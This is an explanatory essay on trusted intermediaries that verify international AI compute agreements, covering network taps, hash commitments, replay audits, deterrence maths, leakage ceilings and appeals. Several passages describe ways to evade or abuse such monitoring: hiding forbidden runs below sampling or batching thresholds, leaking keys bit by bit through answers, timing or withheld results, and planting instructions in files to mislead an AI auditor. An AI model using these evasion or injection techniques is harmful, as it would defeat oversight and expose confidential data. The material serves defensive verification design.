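# Trusted intermediaries for verifying AI compute without exposing confidential data

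## What a trusted intermediary does for each side

A trusted intermediary is a machine, a group of machines or an institution that examines confidential records of what AI hardware has done and passes on only an answer, in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. The party that runs the hardware is called the *prover*, and the party that wants evidence of its compliance is called the *verifier*. These can be a company and its regulator, but much of the recent work addresses the harder case of two governments, each of which expects the other to cheat or steal if it can. Most of that work is still theoretical. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking an agreement and warn that many of the technologies still need to be built and stress-tested.

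Suppose two rival states agree that only approved AI models may run in a certain data centre. The data centre belongs to an operator in one of the two states and holds 200,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models. It does only inference, which means using already trained models to answer requests. The operator accepts the rule but refuses to show its traffic, which is full of customers' questions and documents. It also refuses to show its models' *weights*, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

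Although the case is invented, Cankaya lists its rule, approval before deployment, among those that the United States and China might negotiate, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft extends the rule to models that a company uses only internally. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that the operator and its government act together, that the rival government and its companies do too, and that these rivals want the operator's weights, code and training data.

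### Full access and self-reporting

The rival state could ask for full access. Its engineers could then read the traffic and the model files to check whether every model was on the list, but they could also take a copy of the weights. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and trace it through older arms control. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks might have exposed the civilian biotechnology industry's trade secrets. Digital files make the problem worse, since an inspector who has had access to them can hardly prove later that no copy exists.

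The operator's own report would not be enough for the rival state, because the operator controls the machines that write the logs and can easily fabricate a log of approved models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* states more generally that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. Cankaya expects aggregate figures, such as the total computation in a training run or the split between training and inference, to reveal little about compliance with rules of this kind. For example, an unapproved model can use as many operations to answer questions as an approved one.

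Harack and colleagues also suggest that the tradeoff is severe when a check exposes more than is needed to answer the question, but that there might be no tradeoff if a mechanism could demonstrate compliance without exposing anything else.

### Two separate guarantees

The verifier needs the intermediary to give a correct answer about the real data. If the intermediary reports that only approved models ran, that must be true. The prover needs the intermediary to disclose nothing beyond that answer. Cryptographers call these properties correctness and privacy, and *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) lists them as separate requirements for any joint computation on the private inputs of parties that distrust one another.

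A device can protect the operator's secrets or give the rival state a correct answer without doing both. Suppose the operator builds a sealed box with a green lamp, feeds it the traffic, and wires the lamp to stay on whatever the traffic contains. No secret leaves the box, but the rival learns nothing about the models from the lamp. Now suppose the rival builds the box. It checks every model and lights the lamp only when all of them are on the list, but it also varies the timing by a few thousandths of a second in a pattern that reveals the operator's secrets to anyone with an accurate clock.

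Less obviously, a box that computes correctly and leaks nothing can still fail the verifier if the operator feeds it last month's approved traffic instead of today's. So the verifier's guarantee has to cover both the examination and the link between the examined data and the computation that actually ran.

Aumann and Lindell define security by comparison with an imaginary third party that nobody can corrupt. Each side gives this party its inputs, the party computes the agreed function, and each side receives only its own output. A real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than they could with the imaginary party. Rival states have no such party, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that it is hard to identify an auditor they all trust. The designs in this field are substitutes for that party, and Harack and colleagues concede that none will be perfect.

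### From a request to a verdict

Cankaya's draft shows how the parts of such a substitute could fit together, though it describes a design, not a working installation. Suppose a customer sends a question to the data centre and a model sends back an answer. A *network tap*, a device on the cable that copies passing traffic, computes a *hash* of both, along with everything else on the line. A hash is a short string of fixed length computed from data of any size. The same data always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a different one. In practice, nobody can construct other data to fit a given hash. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier, and the customer's question stays inside the data centre.

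Once the verifier holds a hash, it serves as a *commitment* that binds the operator, fixing what the data was at that moment without revealing it. The operator keeps the data. Weeks later, the verifier picks some commitments at random and issues a *challenge*, a demand that the intermediary examine the data behind them. The operator then loads the stored data into the *auditing environment*, an isolated room or cluster of computers at the operator's site.

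There the intermediary hashes the bytes again. If the new hash differs from the old one, the operator fails the challenge. If they match, the intermediary does a *replay*, in which it runs the recorded computation again with the model the operator claims to have used and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks the model against the approved list and releases the *disclosure*, the information both sides have agreed the verifier may receive. Cankaya would let the disclosure contain only the challenged hashes when nothing is wrong.

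The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A flaw anywhere in it can break the claim, so designers try to keep it small. The two guarantees can have different TCBs. The guarantee that the answer is correct depends on the machine that performs the replay or checks its result, while the guarantee that nothing else gets out may depend instead on whatever controls the outgoing cable.

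A *side channel* is an unintended path for information, such as the lamp in the rival's box, the timing of a message, the power a machine draws or the radio waves it emits.

### Deterring a covert adversary

How strong these defences must be depends on the opponent. Cryptographers traditionally worked with two models. A *semi-honest* adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a *malicious* adversary may do anything. Protection against semi-honest adversaries is efficient but weak, and protection against malicious ones was seldom efficient enough for practical use when Aumann and Lindell wrote. They proposed an intermediate model, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat but does not want the other parties to catch it. They thought this model fit much of business, politics and diplomacy.

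Their definition quantifies the risk by giving each protocol a deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If an adversary follows a strategy that can succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p. In one of their constructions, one party prepares ten encrypted copies of the computation. The other opens nine at random, checks that they are sound, and uses the tenth. A party that has rigged a single copy escapes only if that copy stays closed, which happens one time in ten. With a second safeguard that protects the inputs, ten copies give a deterrence factor of about 9/10, while three copies with a weaker version of the safeguard give 1/2. A higher deterrence factor requires more computation, and the designer chooses the level.

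Cankaya applies the idea to treaties with a rule of thumb that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose an unapproved model would bring the operator's state an advantage worth 10 units, and exposure would bring it a loss of 200 units through sanctions and lost trust. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 5 per cent. Repetition also helps the verifier, because an operator that wants a lasting benefit has to run the forbidden model repeatedly, and being detected once is enough to expose it. If each run carried an independent 1 per cent risk of detection, 300 runs would carry a risk of about 95 per cent.

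Theft of weights is different, because the thief needs to succeed only once and keeps what it took. Aumann and Lindell anticipate this problem in general terms. In one version of their definition, a cheater obtains the other side's secret inputs even if it is caught, which they liken to letting captured bank robbers keep the money. In a stricter version, a cheater who is caught learns nothing.

Deterrence depends heavily on whether a thief who is caught loses the secret. Let G be the value of the stolen secret, C the penalty for exposure and ε the chance of detection. If exposure deprives the thief of the secret, deterrence requires ε × C > (1 − ε) × G. If the thief keeps the secret even when exposed, it requires ε × C > G. Suppose one set of weights is worth as much as the whole penalty, so that G = C. Any chance of detection above one half then deters a thief who would lose the secret,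 but no chance of detection deters one who would keep it, because that thief breaks even when detection is certain.

The covert-adversary model suits the verifier's guarantee much better than the prover's. Nobody can recall stolen weights from a foreign intelligence service, so the intermediary has to prevent the leak, not just have a good chance of discovering it afterwards. For a related reason, Cankaya treats the two directions unequally. Around the operator's ordinary servers, it may be enough to keep hidden communication too slow for useful work. In the auditing environment, where devices under the verifier's control handle weights and customer data, Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits can matter. A few bits cannot carry a model, since a trillion eight-bit weights come to eight trillion bits, but even one bit can answer a yes-or-no question that the agreement never covered,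 such as whether the operator's armed forces are among its customers.

Deterrence can also fail for simpler reasons. Cankaya admits that an attacker could rehearse on a replica of the equipment and strike only once the attack was reliable, although the attack would still have to defeat every layer of defence at once. A state that has already decided to leave the agreement has little to lose from exposure. Because a hardware fault can also cause a mismatch, an accused state can always blame one.

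Evidence of cheating may not convince outsiders either. According to *Calling Out Cheaters*, an honest party that detects cheating in the basic covert model cannot prove it to a judge or any other third party. The paper presents a protocol that gives the honest party a certificate it can publish. The certificate reveals nothing about that party's input, and a malicious party cannot forge one to frame an innocent party. This would matter between states, because allies and neutral countries would impose part of any penalty and would want to see proof.

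### Who must trust what

The intermediary could take three main forms. A mutually trusted processor is a single device that both states trust to compute correctly and leak nothing. Unilaterally trusted processors are machines that each state made or vetted for itself. They release an answer only when their results agree, so each state relies on its own machine and on the equipment that connects and confines them all. Human inspectors read the confidential material and report only the agreed finding. The operator must trust them not to reveal what they remember, and the rival state must trust their judgement.

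For every design, we should ask who must trust what, because an intermediary that one side trusts may be unacceptable to the other. For example, a rival state may fully trust a processor from its own best laboratory, while the operator may refuse to give that processor access to its model weights.

### Undeclared data centres

Any intermediary works at a site that the verifier knows about. At best, it can establish that only approved models ran in the 200,000-GPU data centre. If the same state has another data centre that it never declared, it can run the unapproved model there, and the intermediary's answers about the first site will still be true.

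Baker and colleagues distinguish two problems. Checking declared computing means verifying that models and outputs were produced as the prover claims and have the required properties. Ruling out undeclared computing means accounting for all use of the known data centres, and then establishing that nobody has hidden ones or large scattered collections of chips. An intermediary can help to account for the known data centres, but it cannot see hidden ones. A reader raised this objection to the forum version of Cankaya's draft, in an exchange under the heading *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, arguing that the states would need, at a minimum, a chip-tracking system that they both trust. The reply accepted the point, placed it outside the scope of the design, and described the solutions as more political than technical.

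Harack and colleagues explain that the gap is hard to close because a state can easily show that a data centre exists but can hardly show that no other one does. It helps that chips are physical and finite. If trade records show that the operator's state has acquired 250,000 GPUs, and intermediaries account for 200,000, then at most 50,000 of the known chips are being used for something else. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production would make this calculation misleading.

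The remainder could also be large enough to matter. Cankaya describes inference units of a few hundred processors that need no fast link to the rest of the data centre, and 50,000 GPUs would be enough for more than a hundred of them. To find hidden sites, states would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence work, staff interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of the last three as unclear.

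## Agreeing on what may be disclosed and how a failed check is handled

Before an intermediary starts work in the 200,000-GPU data centre, the two states must agree on what it will examine, what it may report, and what they will do if it reports a problem. A treaty clause such as "only approved models may run" specifies none of this. The intermediary needs exact instructions, and each state will want to check them for anything the other has secretly added.

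One practical way to write the instructions is as a *plan*, a file that specifies the input data, every step of the computation, and the output. Some steps are ordinary code, whose exact text both parties sign. Others are written instructions to a named language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, and handle questions of meaning that code cannot easily settle. The intermediary runs only what both parties have signed. A prototype runs such plans in a commercial secure processor, although no hostile party has yet tried to break it. Drafting a plan is much like drafting a contract, except that the two sides can test a draft on invented data and count its mistakes before they sign.

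### The terms of a plan

To check the rule about approved models, the operator would supply the stored traffic behind the challenged hashes, the files of the model it claims to have used, and the settings for repeating the computation. The rival would supply its challenges and the approved list. The operator should take the most care in deciding what to leave out, because data that never enters the auditing environment cannot leak from it. For example, it can leave out its encryption keys, which have no bearing on which models ran.

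Both sides then fix the program by signing its hash. Baker and colleagues distinguish fixed tests, whose every step the parties specify in advance, from iterative testing, in which a human or AI auditor designs each new test based on the last result. Fixed tests are easier to vet, but writing them takes a great deal of foresight, even if the plan helps by prescribing a format for the operator's records. An iterative auditor can follow up on anything odd, but a human auditor will remember confidential findings. The parties can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards, though Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when AI auditors will be capable and reliable enough.

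The plan also has to list the questions that the verifier may ask. "Is the hash of this model on the approved list?" has one right answer, but "Did the customer put the model to a harmful use?" does not. An experiment in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives an idea of how much the answers to loose questions can vary. A language model inspects private files inside a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner. The verifier uses a second language model, which breaks a broad question into a series of narrow ones and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" in reply.

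Rowstron tested the system on the code of 21 published computer science projects, treating the code as secret and emulating the secure hardware because the test machine had none that was suitable. When the verifier's model was given the wrong paper, it reported in all 21 cases that the code did not implement the paper. With the right paper, it reported a full match in 18 cases, and Rowstron inspected the other three and thought those results were justified. The model also answered three questions about the code alone, such as whether it was of production or prototype quality. Of the 63 answers, 18 differed between the two runs, even though the code was the same. If a treaty counted every "no" as a breach, an operator could pass one day and fail the next without changing anything.

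The output format should leave no room for free text. Rowstron's system passes every reply through a simple filter that blocks anything except the four permitted words. Cankaya keeps timestamps out of the network tap's output because nobody can check their last digits, which could carry a hidden message. Each side records the arrival times itself instead. For the same reason, the plan should fix when answers are sent, for example at noon every day, so that the rival can't infer how long the check took.

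It is harder to agree on how long the operator must keep its records. The rival wants them kept for a long time, because Cankaya's design allows later challenges with better software than existed when the operator made the record. An operator that meant to cheat would have to guess what future software might detect. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping data for a month adds on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it with a large model. But longer storage exposes more traffic to theft, and the operator may have promised its customers to delete it. The plan therefore needs a date after which the operator may delete a record. Without one, an operator that had deleted records in good faith would look the same as one that had destroyed evidence, since Cankaya treats a missing record as a failed challenge.

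Finally, the plan has to specify who must sign changes to the program. If the rival could change it alone, it could turn a check of models into a search of customers' documents. Both sides should therefore probably have to sign, although this lets the operator block a better test by refusing. The old program should stay in force until both have signed, and a refusal that lasts past a set deadline should go to whatever body handles disputes. When they sign, the two sides should also agree on whether the new program may examine old records, because the operator accepted the risk of storing last year's traffic on the understanding that only last year's program would read it.

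### How much an answer can carry

Even if the rival has still managed to hide something in the program or controls the machine that runs it, the output format limits how much information can leak. One bit is the information in a choice between two alternatives, so an answer with m possible values can carry at most log₂(m) bits, and n such answers can carry at most n × log₂(m). This limit holds whatever the program or machine does, provided that no information leaves by another route.

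Each answer in Rowstron's scheme is one of four words, so it can carry up to 2 bits. The prover sets a limit on the number of questions at the start of a session, and the auditor enforces it. With the suggested limit of about 40, a session can leak at most about 80 bits. Rowstron considers an attack in which a malicious verifier asks "Is the first bit of the secret key 1?" and then repeats the question for each later bit. A straightforward reply leaks one bit. To get two, the verifier would have to trick the auditor into using "unsure" and "error" as code as well, which the filter would allow because it permits all four words.

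A limit of 40 answers per session protects a typical 256-bit encryption key within a single session, but not over several. Forty answers can reveal 80 bits, and a thief could not feasibly guess the other 176, so Rowstron concludes that the limit puts such keys out of reach. However, 128 answers can carry the whole key, and the verifier would have that many during the fourth session. An agreement that runs for years therefore needs a limit on the total number of answers as well as on each session. Limits can also interfere with the audit itself. Rowstron's 21 audits took between 23 and 54 questions each, so a limit of 40 for a whole audit would have cut seven of them short.

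Large secrets are much safer. The table gives the most that three reporting schemes could carry in a year.

| What the verifier receives | Ceiling for one year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 four-way answers a day | 730,000 bits, or about 91 kilobytes |
| 1,000 pass-or-fail answers a day | 365,000 bits, or about 46 kilobytes |
| One pass-or-fail answer a day | 365 bits, or about 46 bytes |

At 91 kilobytes a year, a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 11 million years to leak. But even the slowest scheme in the table could leak a 256-bit key in less than nine months. Limiting output cannot protect such a small secret for long, so the operator should keep its keys out of the auditing environment.

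These ceilings assume that a malicious program chooses every answer to carry as much information as possible. An honest check reveals far less, because the rival can nearly always predict the result. If a check fails with probability p, its result carries on average −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. For a check that fails once in 1,000 times, this is about 0.011 bits. At 1,000 such checks a day, a year of results would carry about 4,200 bits, revealing only which checks had failed.

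The operator can rely on the lower figure only if it trusts the whole program and the machine that runs it. To rely on the ceiling, it needs to trust only the output filter and the barriers against other leaks. The filter can be a few lines of code, so a cautious operator would use the ceiling when negotiating.

*Batching* reduces the maximum information released by merging many results into one. If the intermediary runs 1,000 checks a day and reports only whether all of them passed, it releases at most one bit a day instead of 1,000. But if each check has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone will cause the intermediary to report a failure on about 63 per cent of days. The two states could agree that the intermediary should report a failure only when more than five checks fail in a day. False alarms alone would then cause a failure report about once in 1,700 days.

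A threshold also lets the operator hide a small violation. Suppose it devotes 400 of its 200,000 GPUs to an unapproved model and the checks sample all the traffic evenly. This adds about two real failures a day to the one false alarm, and the daily report still comes out clean about nine days in ten. Over a month, though, the chance of at least one bad report is about 93 per cent. Batching therefore suits violations that have to continue for a long time, but would be a poor way to look for a single forbidden use.

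Limits on *adaptive* questions, which the verifier chooses after seeing earlier answers, make it possible for the operator to review every question before any answer goes out. The operator can read a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions, but if each question depends on the previous answers, there are more than a million possible questions over 20 rounds, too many for anyone to vet. Fixing the list does not reduce the maximum amount the answers can reveal. Either way, 20 answers can carry 20 bits, enough for the rival to single out one customer among a million if each answer halves the remaining possibilities.

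Honest audits also benefit from follow-up questions, and the verifier's model in Rowstron's system chooses each one based on the last reply. Rowstron suggests an extension in which the prover approves each question before the auditor answers it. This would stop the crude attack on a key, but it would also show the prover every question in advance.

### Tests that the operator may not read

Some tests are of little use once the operator has seen them. Suppose a model can join the approved list only if it gives no useful help with biological weapons. An operator that had read the test questions could train the model to answer just those questions unhelpfully and keep the dangerous skill. But an operator that cannot read the test cannot be sure that it checks only for help with biological weapons. A hidden test with access to the traffic could return "fail" whenever it found a certain customer's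 name, letting the rival identify the operator's customers through an answer that the plan permits.

Baker and colleagues raise this dilemma and offer partial remedies. One is to have each hidden test release very little information, perhaps only a pass or fail result. This limits how much information leaks but not what it is about, and 1,000 hidden tests could still release up to 1,000 bits.

Based on that example, I think a better remedy is to run the hidden test inside a program that the operator has read and approved, as Baker and colleagues propose.

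The program could let the test question the model and score its replies without giving the test access to individual weights. If the program also blocks access to customer traffic, the test cannot search that traffic for customer names.

The rival could also show the operator more of its tests and accept that the operator will prepare for them. More broadly, Baker and colleagues suggest letting outsiders scrutinise some of the methods and keeping others secret, so that a cheat has to allow for checks it does not know about.

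A plan can also include a step that checks whether the rival's hidden question is within the agreed scope and rejects it if not, without showing it to the operator. For questions in ordinary language, this step would need a language model, which might wrongly accept a cleverly worded question.

As a further safeguard, the rival could commit to each hidden test by giving the operator a hash of the test before running it, then revealing the test afterwards. The operator could then see whether the rival had asked for more than it should, but could not undo a leak. Each test could also be used only once.

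### Refusals, faults and delays

So far we have counted only what the rival learns from the answers it receives, but it can also learn something from a missing answer. Suppose the operator may veto questions, and it approves the same question about nine of its models but refuses it for the tenth. The rival now knows that the tenth model is unusual in some way. To prevent this, the plan could require the operator to accept or reject types of question before it knows which records they will concern. The plan also needs a rule for outright refusal. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate could count as a breach of procedure and give grounds to presume a real violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

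Faults are harder to handle because they can also be accidental. Cankaya describes a malicious device that produces a wrong result. In a design that releases an answer only when several processors agree, the wrong result blocks the release, and the rival learns one bit of information from the missing answer. For instance, the device could produce a wrong result only if the data includes a certain customer.

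The timing of an answer can leak confidential information as well as indicate a fault. A pass-or-fail answer that can be sent at any minute of the day has 2 × 1,440 = 2,880 distinguishable forms, so it can carry about 11.5 bits. Rowstron's simplest questions took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer, depending largely on how much the auditor had to look up and think through. A malicious verifier could therefore word a question so that the search takes longer if a secret has a certain value. Rowstron suggests holding every reply for a constant time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. Cankaya proposes that equipment controlled by the operator forward answers in batches or at random times.

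No hardware is free of faults, so Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a *fault budget*, a rate of faults above which a device is suspected and investigated. Suppose a sound device fails to give one answer in 1,000 on average, and the budget allows five failures per 1,000. A sound device would exceed the budget in only about one of every 1,700 batches of 1,000 answers. A malicious device could stay within the budget and still send information by choosing which answers to withhold. There are about 8 trillion ways to withhold up to five answers in 1,000, so the pattern of missing answers could carry up to 43 bits per batch, compared with 1,000 bits if nobody counted faults.

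Cankaya is concerned with the verifier's device, but the operator needs a budget too, because the operator could use a breakdown to suppress an incriminating answer. The two budgets should be separate so that neither side can use up the other's. Retries should also count, since a rival that can demand a second attempt gets a second chance to signal. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage through failures and retries would be acceptable, if any.

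### What an alarm can mean

When the auditing environment replays a recorded request with an approved model, it may get a different answer from the one on record. Cankaya points out that auditors cannot tell the cause from the mismatch alone. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, the software may have misjudged an unusual case, or the operator may have run another model and lied about it.

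Missing data or a wrong hash fails the challenge outright. A replay that gives a different answer calls for an investigation, because the operator may have recorded a setting wrongly. For example, the exact result can depend on how many requests the GPU processed together, so an error in that number in the log can cause a mismatch even if the operator ran the right model.

The easiest next step is to run the replay again. If the second attempt reproduces the recorded answer, the fault was probably in the auditing environment. If it gives the same mismatch, the cause is more likely the original computation or what the operator recorded about it.

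A *false positive* in the narrower sense occurs when the machines work properly but the examination produces the wrong result. Suppose the agreement also forbids using a model to spread lies about politicians, and the auditor flags a request because it contains a politician's name. The operator knows the name refers to a customer's product. An appeals process would let the operator show this inside the auditing environment, under instructions both sides have signed, so the rival would learn whether the appeal succeeded but would not see the product documents.

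The operator could appeal in two ways. It might make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelt word, and show that the alarm then disappears. Or it might propose a second question whose answer explains the first answer, such as whether the name appears in the customer's product catalogue. Because a guilty operator could keep trying edits until one worked, the intermediary would record every appeal and every rejection in a log that nobody can alter. An honest operator's log should show an occasional successful correction, and a long run of rejected attempts would look suspicious.

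### Whether an innocent operator can always clear itself

The argument for appeals is that some fact makes a false alarm false, and the wrongly accused party has every reason to produce that fact, whereas a guilty party has none to produce. On this view, nearly any dispute can be resolved inside the trusted intermediary, and the parties can use a very sensitive detector because appeals will correct its mistakes.

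The argument works well when the record is complete and the auditor has misread it. Rowstron compared the system's verdicts with those of a coding tool that had full access to the same files, and the tool disagreed with 11 of the verdicts. In three projects, the system had found fault with the cryptography, while the tool found no cryptographic code. Neither verdict is certain, since the tool was also a language model and Rowstron did not check every statement by hand. But the owner of the code could settle the disagreement by having the intermediary search a fixed set of files.

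Rowstron's design would also help an accused prover see what went wrong. At the end of a session, the auditor writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the prover can open it. The prover can then show the account to a court. But if the prover planted instructions in its files to mislead the auditor, it can also keep the evidence hidden by not decrypting the account. A court could order the prover to hand over the key, but a rival state usually could not.

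The argument is weaker in other cases, because the cause of a false alarm may leave no evidence. A flipped bit in a GPU's memory may have changed one answer and left no trace. An operator that didn't record how many requests it processed together cannot reconstruct the number later, and a record that would have cleared the operator may have been deleted on schedule. Commitments also limit the first form of appeal, because a corrected copy no longer matches the hash. The operator can use the copy to show what triggered the alarm, but cannot replace the original with it.

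An operator may also have evidence it can't use, because the document that explains a suspicious request is a military secret and the operator's government would rather lose the appeal than disclose it. A guilty operator can also invent evidence, for example by writing a product catalogue the day after the alarm, so the intermediary should give much more weight to documents that the operator committed to before the alarm.

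So an operator that cannot clear itself is not necessarily guilty, and some alarms will stay unresolved. The parties can still learn from how many there are. Cankaya wants them to test the system before deployment to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. If tests have shown that about one check in 1,000 leaves an unexplained alarm, one such alarm in 1,000 checks means little, but ten would be very hard to attribute to chance if the errors are independent.

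Another objection to a very sensitive detector is that constant false alarms would teach the verifier to ignore them. At 1,000 checks a day and one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the rival's analysts would face 365 false alarms a year, and a single real violation would look like another false alarm. Appeals would remove many of them, but somebody has to prepare and judge each appeal, and people who have seen 300 false alarms will probably check the next alarm less carefully.

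Cankaya also argues that deterrence weakens if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction. In the earlier example, deterrence required a chance of detection above 5 per cent. Suppose the checks catch a forbidden run 20 per cent of the time, but the operator can explain away nine alarms in ten. Its chance of being held responsible is then only 2 per cent, too low to deter it. If the rival instead treats every bug as a deliberate violation, Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

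### Wider disclosure and attribution

The two states need to agree in advance on a sequence of steps for alarms that survive an appeal. Baker and colleagues would begin with a request for clarification. They point to the permanent consultative commissions used in arms control, in which experts from both sides deal with ambiguities and technical violations as they arise.

If that does not settle the matter, the verifier can take more samples from the suspicious part of the data centre. By Cankaya's figures, 300 random samples have a 26 per cent chance of catching a violation that affects one record in 1,000, while 3,000 samples have a 95 per cent chance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, similarly responds to some ambiguous findings with a slow and costly recount of a facility's nuclear material. Baker and colleagues note that the cost gives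 the prover a reason to keep careful records.

Next, with the operator's cooperation, the tests could release more than a yes or no. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or a small amount of training or customer data, so each increase should have its own limit. People could then begin to look at the records directly, starting with the operator's own employees whose work is most relevant. Only much later might the verifier's staff read the code, and the operator would then have lost the confidentiality that the intermediary was there to protect.

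In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its machines during the investigation. That would stop any violation on those machines, but at a high economic cost. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state cannot build up a serious violation from many small incidents that it could explain away one by one. However, these penalties would sometimes fall on honest operators with unreliable hardware.

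Cankaya says the sequence must end in a finding of either technical error or malice, but does not explain how to reach one. If the finding is malice, the states still have to decide who was responsible. Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report violations. A cloud provider or host government should notice a violation on its own machines or territory sooner than a foreign verifier would. Suppose a customer renting GPUs loads an unapproved model. If the operator reports it, the customer is probably to blame, but if the operator stays silent, that suggests it was complicit. The same reasoning applies to a government that fails to report its own companies.

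This rule gives the operator a good reason to look for violations, but it can cast suspicion on the wrong party. An operator that honestly missed a customer's violation would look guilty, and a guilty operator could report a small customer to divert attention from itself.

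## Proving that the examined data matches the computation that ran

Even a perfect intermediary cannot show the rival state that the operator complied if the operator chooses which data the intermediary examines. An operator could run an unapproved model but submit only records of approved requests, and the intermediary would correctly report that those records contain no violations.

To confirm that the examined data matches the computation that ran, the rival needs a record made during the computation by equipment that the operator cannot alter, and a test of whether the recorded answer came from the model that the operator names. Hashes made at the edge of the data centre provide the record, and replay provides the test. Without replay, the operator could commit to a forbidden model's answer and later attribute it to an approved model. It could also submit data from a different computation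 if there were no hashes to check the data against.

### Following one request

Customer requests reach the data centre encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the site decrypts them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a network tap just behind this gateway, so that all traffic between the computing cluster and the outside world passes through it. The tap, which they call a Secure Gateway Device, also cleans up parts of the traffic that could hide messages. They have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second but have not yet tested any hardware.

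The tap hashes traffic without interpreting it, in groups of packets, the small units into which networks divide data. One group may hold half the contract, part of another customer's question and a piece of a software update. The two states set the grouping rule in advance. Cankaya keeps the tap this simple to give an attacker very little to exploit. The summary leaves by the same link, and the tap hashes that too. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent the rival nothing else.

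The operator also writes a *manifest*, a list of which hashes belong to which objects. For example, an entry might show that hashes 4,001 to 4,020 contain the contract and its summary, and that approved model 12 wrote the summary. In Cankaya's draft, the operator gives the full manifest only to the intermediary. The operator can also publish a version with labels such as "prompt completion" or "file download", which help the rival choose which hashes to challenge. Without labels, the rival would have to challenge long runs of hashes to be sure of getting whole files. The operator could mislabel something, but the intermediary would find out when it compared the label with the data.

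If the rival later challenges the hashes that cover the contract, the operator loads the manifest entries and the replay settings along with the traffic. The intermediary has to check the hashes, reassemble the contract and the summary from the packets, compare them with the manifest, and then replay the model. If the site encrypts its internal traffic, the tap will have hashed encrypted data. The operator then also has to supply the old session keys, so it can't keep every key out of the auditing environment.

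In principle, the intermediary should be able to use what entered the cluster to recompute nearly everything that left it. But real links also carry remote logins, file transfers and diagnostics such as GPU temperatures, and rerunning the computation will not reproduce a temperature reading. Cankaya and colleagues propose rules to limit such data. Cankaya's draft leaves open how much of a real data centre's traffic an intermediary could explain by recomputing it.

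### What a random sample can establish

Checking every request would mean running the whole data centre twice, so the rival checks a sample. Let p be the share of records that break the rule. A record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p. If the rival draws n records independently, all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

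This gives the 95 per cent chance for 3,000 samples and a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, since (0.999)^3,000 is about 0.05. If all 3,000 checks come back clean, the rival can rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a higher rate would have produced such a clean sample less than one time in 20. The probability that the operator is honest also depends on what the rival had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent.

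The formula contains no term for the size of the fleet. Each draw has a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a violation whether the data centre answers a million requests a day or 17 billion. (Strictly, the formula assumes that the rival could draw the same record twice, but this hardly matters when the sample is a tiny part of the whole.)

However, the number of violations that could go undetected grows with the number of GPUs. As a worst case, Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a second. The 200,000 GPUs would then produce 400 million tokens a second, or about 17 billion requests a day if the average request takes 2,000 tokens. A violation rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 17 million forbidden requests a day, equal to the full output of 200 GPUs.

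The rival has to keep checking to rule out lower violation rates. The table assumes 3,000 checks a day and a steady violation rate of 0.01 per cent.

| Days of checking | Total checks | Chance of at least one detection | Forbidden requests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 26% | 1.7 million |
| 3 | 9,000 | 59% | 5.2 million |
| 10 | 30,000 | 95% | 17 million |
| 30 | 90,000 | 99.99% | 52 million |

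At the lower rate, it takes ten days instead of one to reach a 95 per cent chance of detection, but the operator has sent the same 17 million forbidden requests by then. With 3,000 checks among 17 billion requests, each forbidden request has about one chance in 5.8 million of being in the sample, so the operator can expect to get about 5.8 million through before the first detection. This kind of sampling works well against an unapproved model that serves millions of people, but it would almost never find a single request for help with a weapon. The two states would therefore have to decide how many forbidden requests would matter, and Cankaya asks readers for help with that question.

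### The assumptions behind the formula

The operator must not be able to predict which records the rival will draw, or it could send forbidden work through the others. Drawing the sample at random after the hashes have arrived mostly prevents this. However, the rival draws hashes of traffic, so a long answer is more likely to come up than a short one. An unapproved model that computes for hours and returns one line would take up almost none of the traffic. In that case, p is a poor measure of the share of the computing, because it is a share of the bytes crossing the boundary.

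The records must also be complete, because the rival cannot draw a request that never passed a tap.

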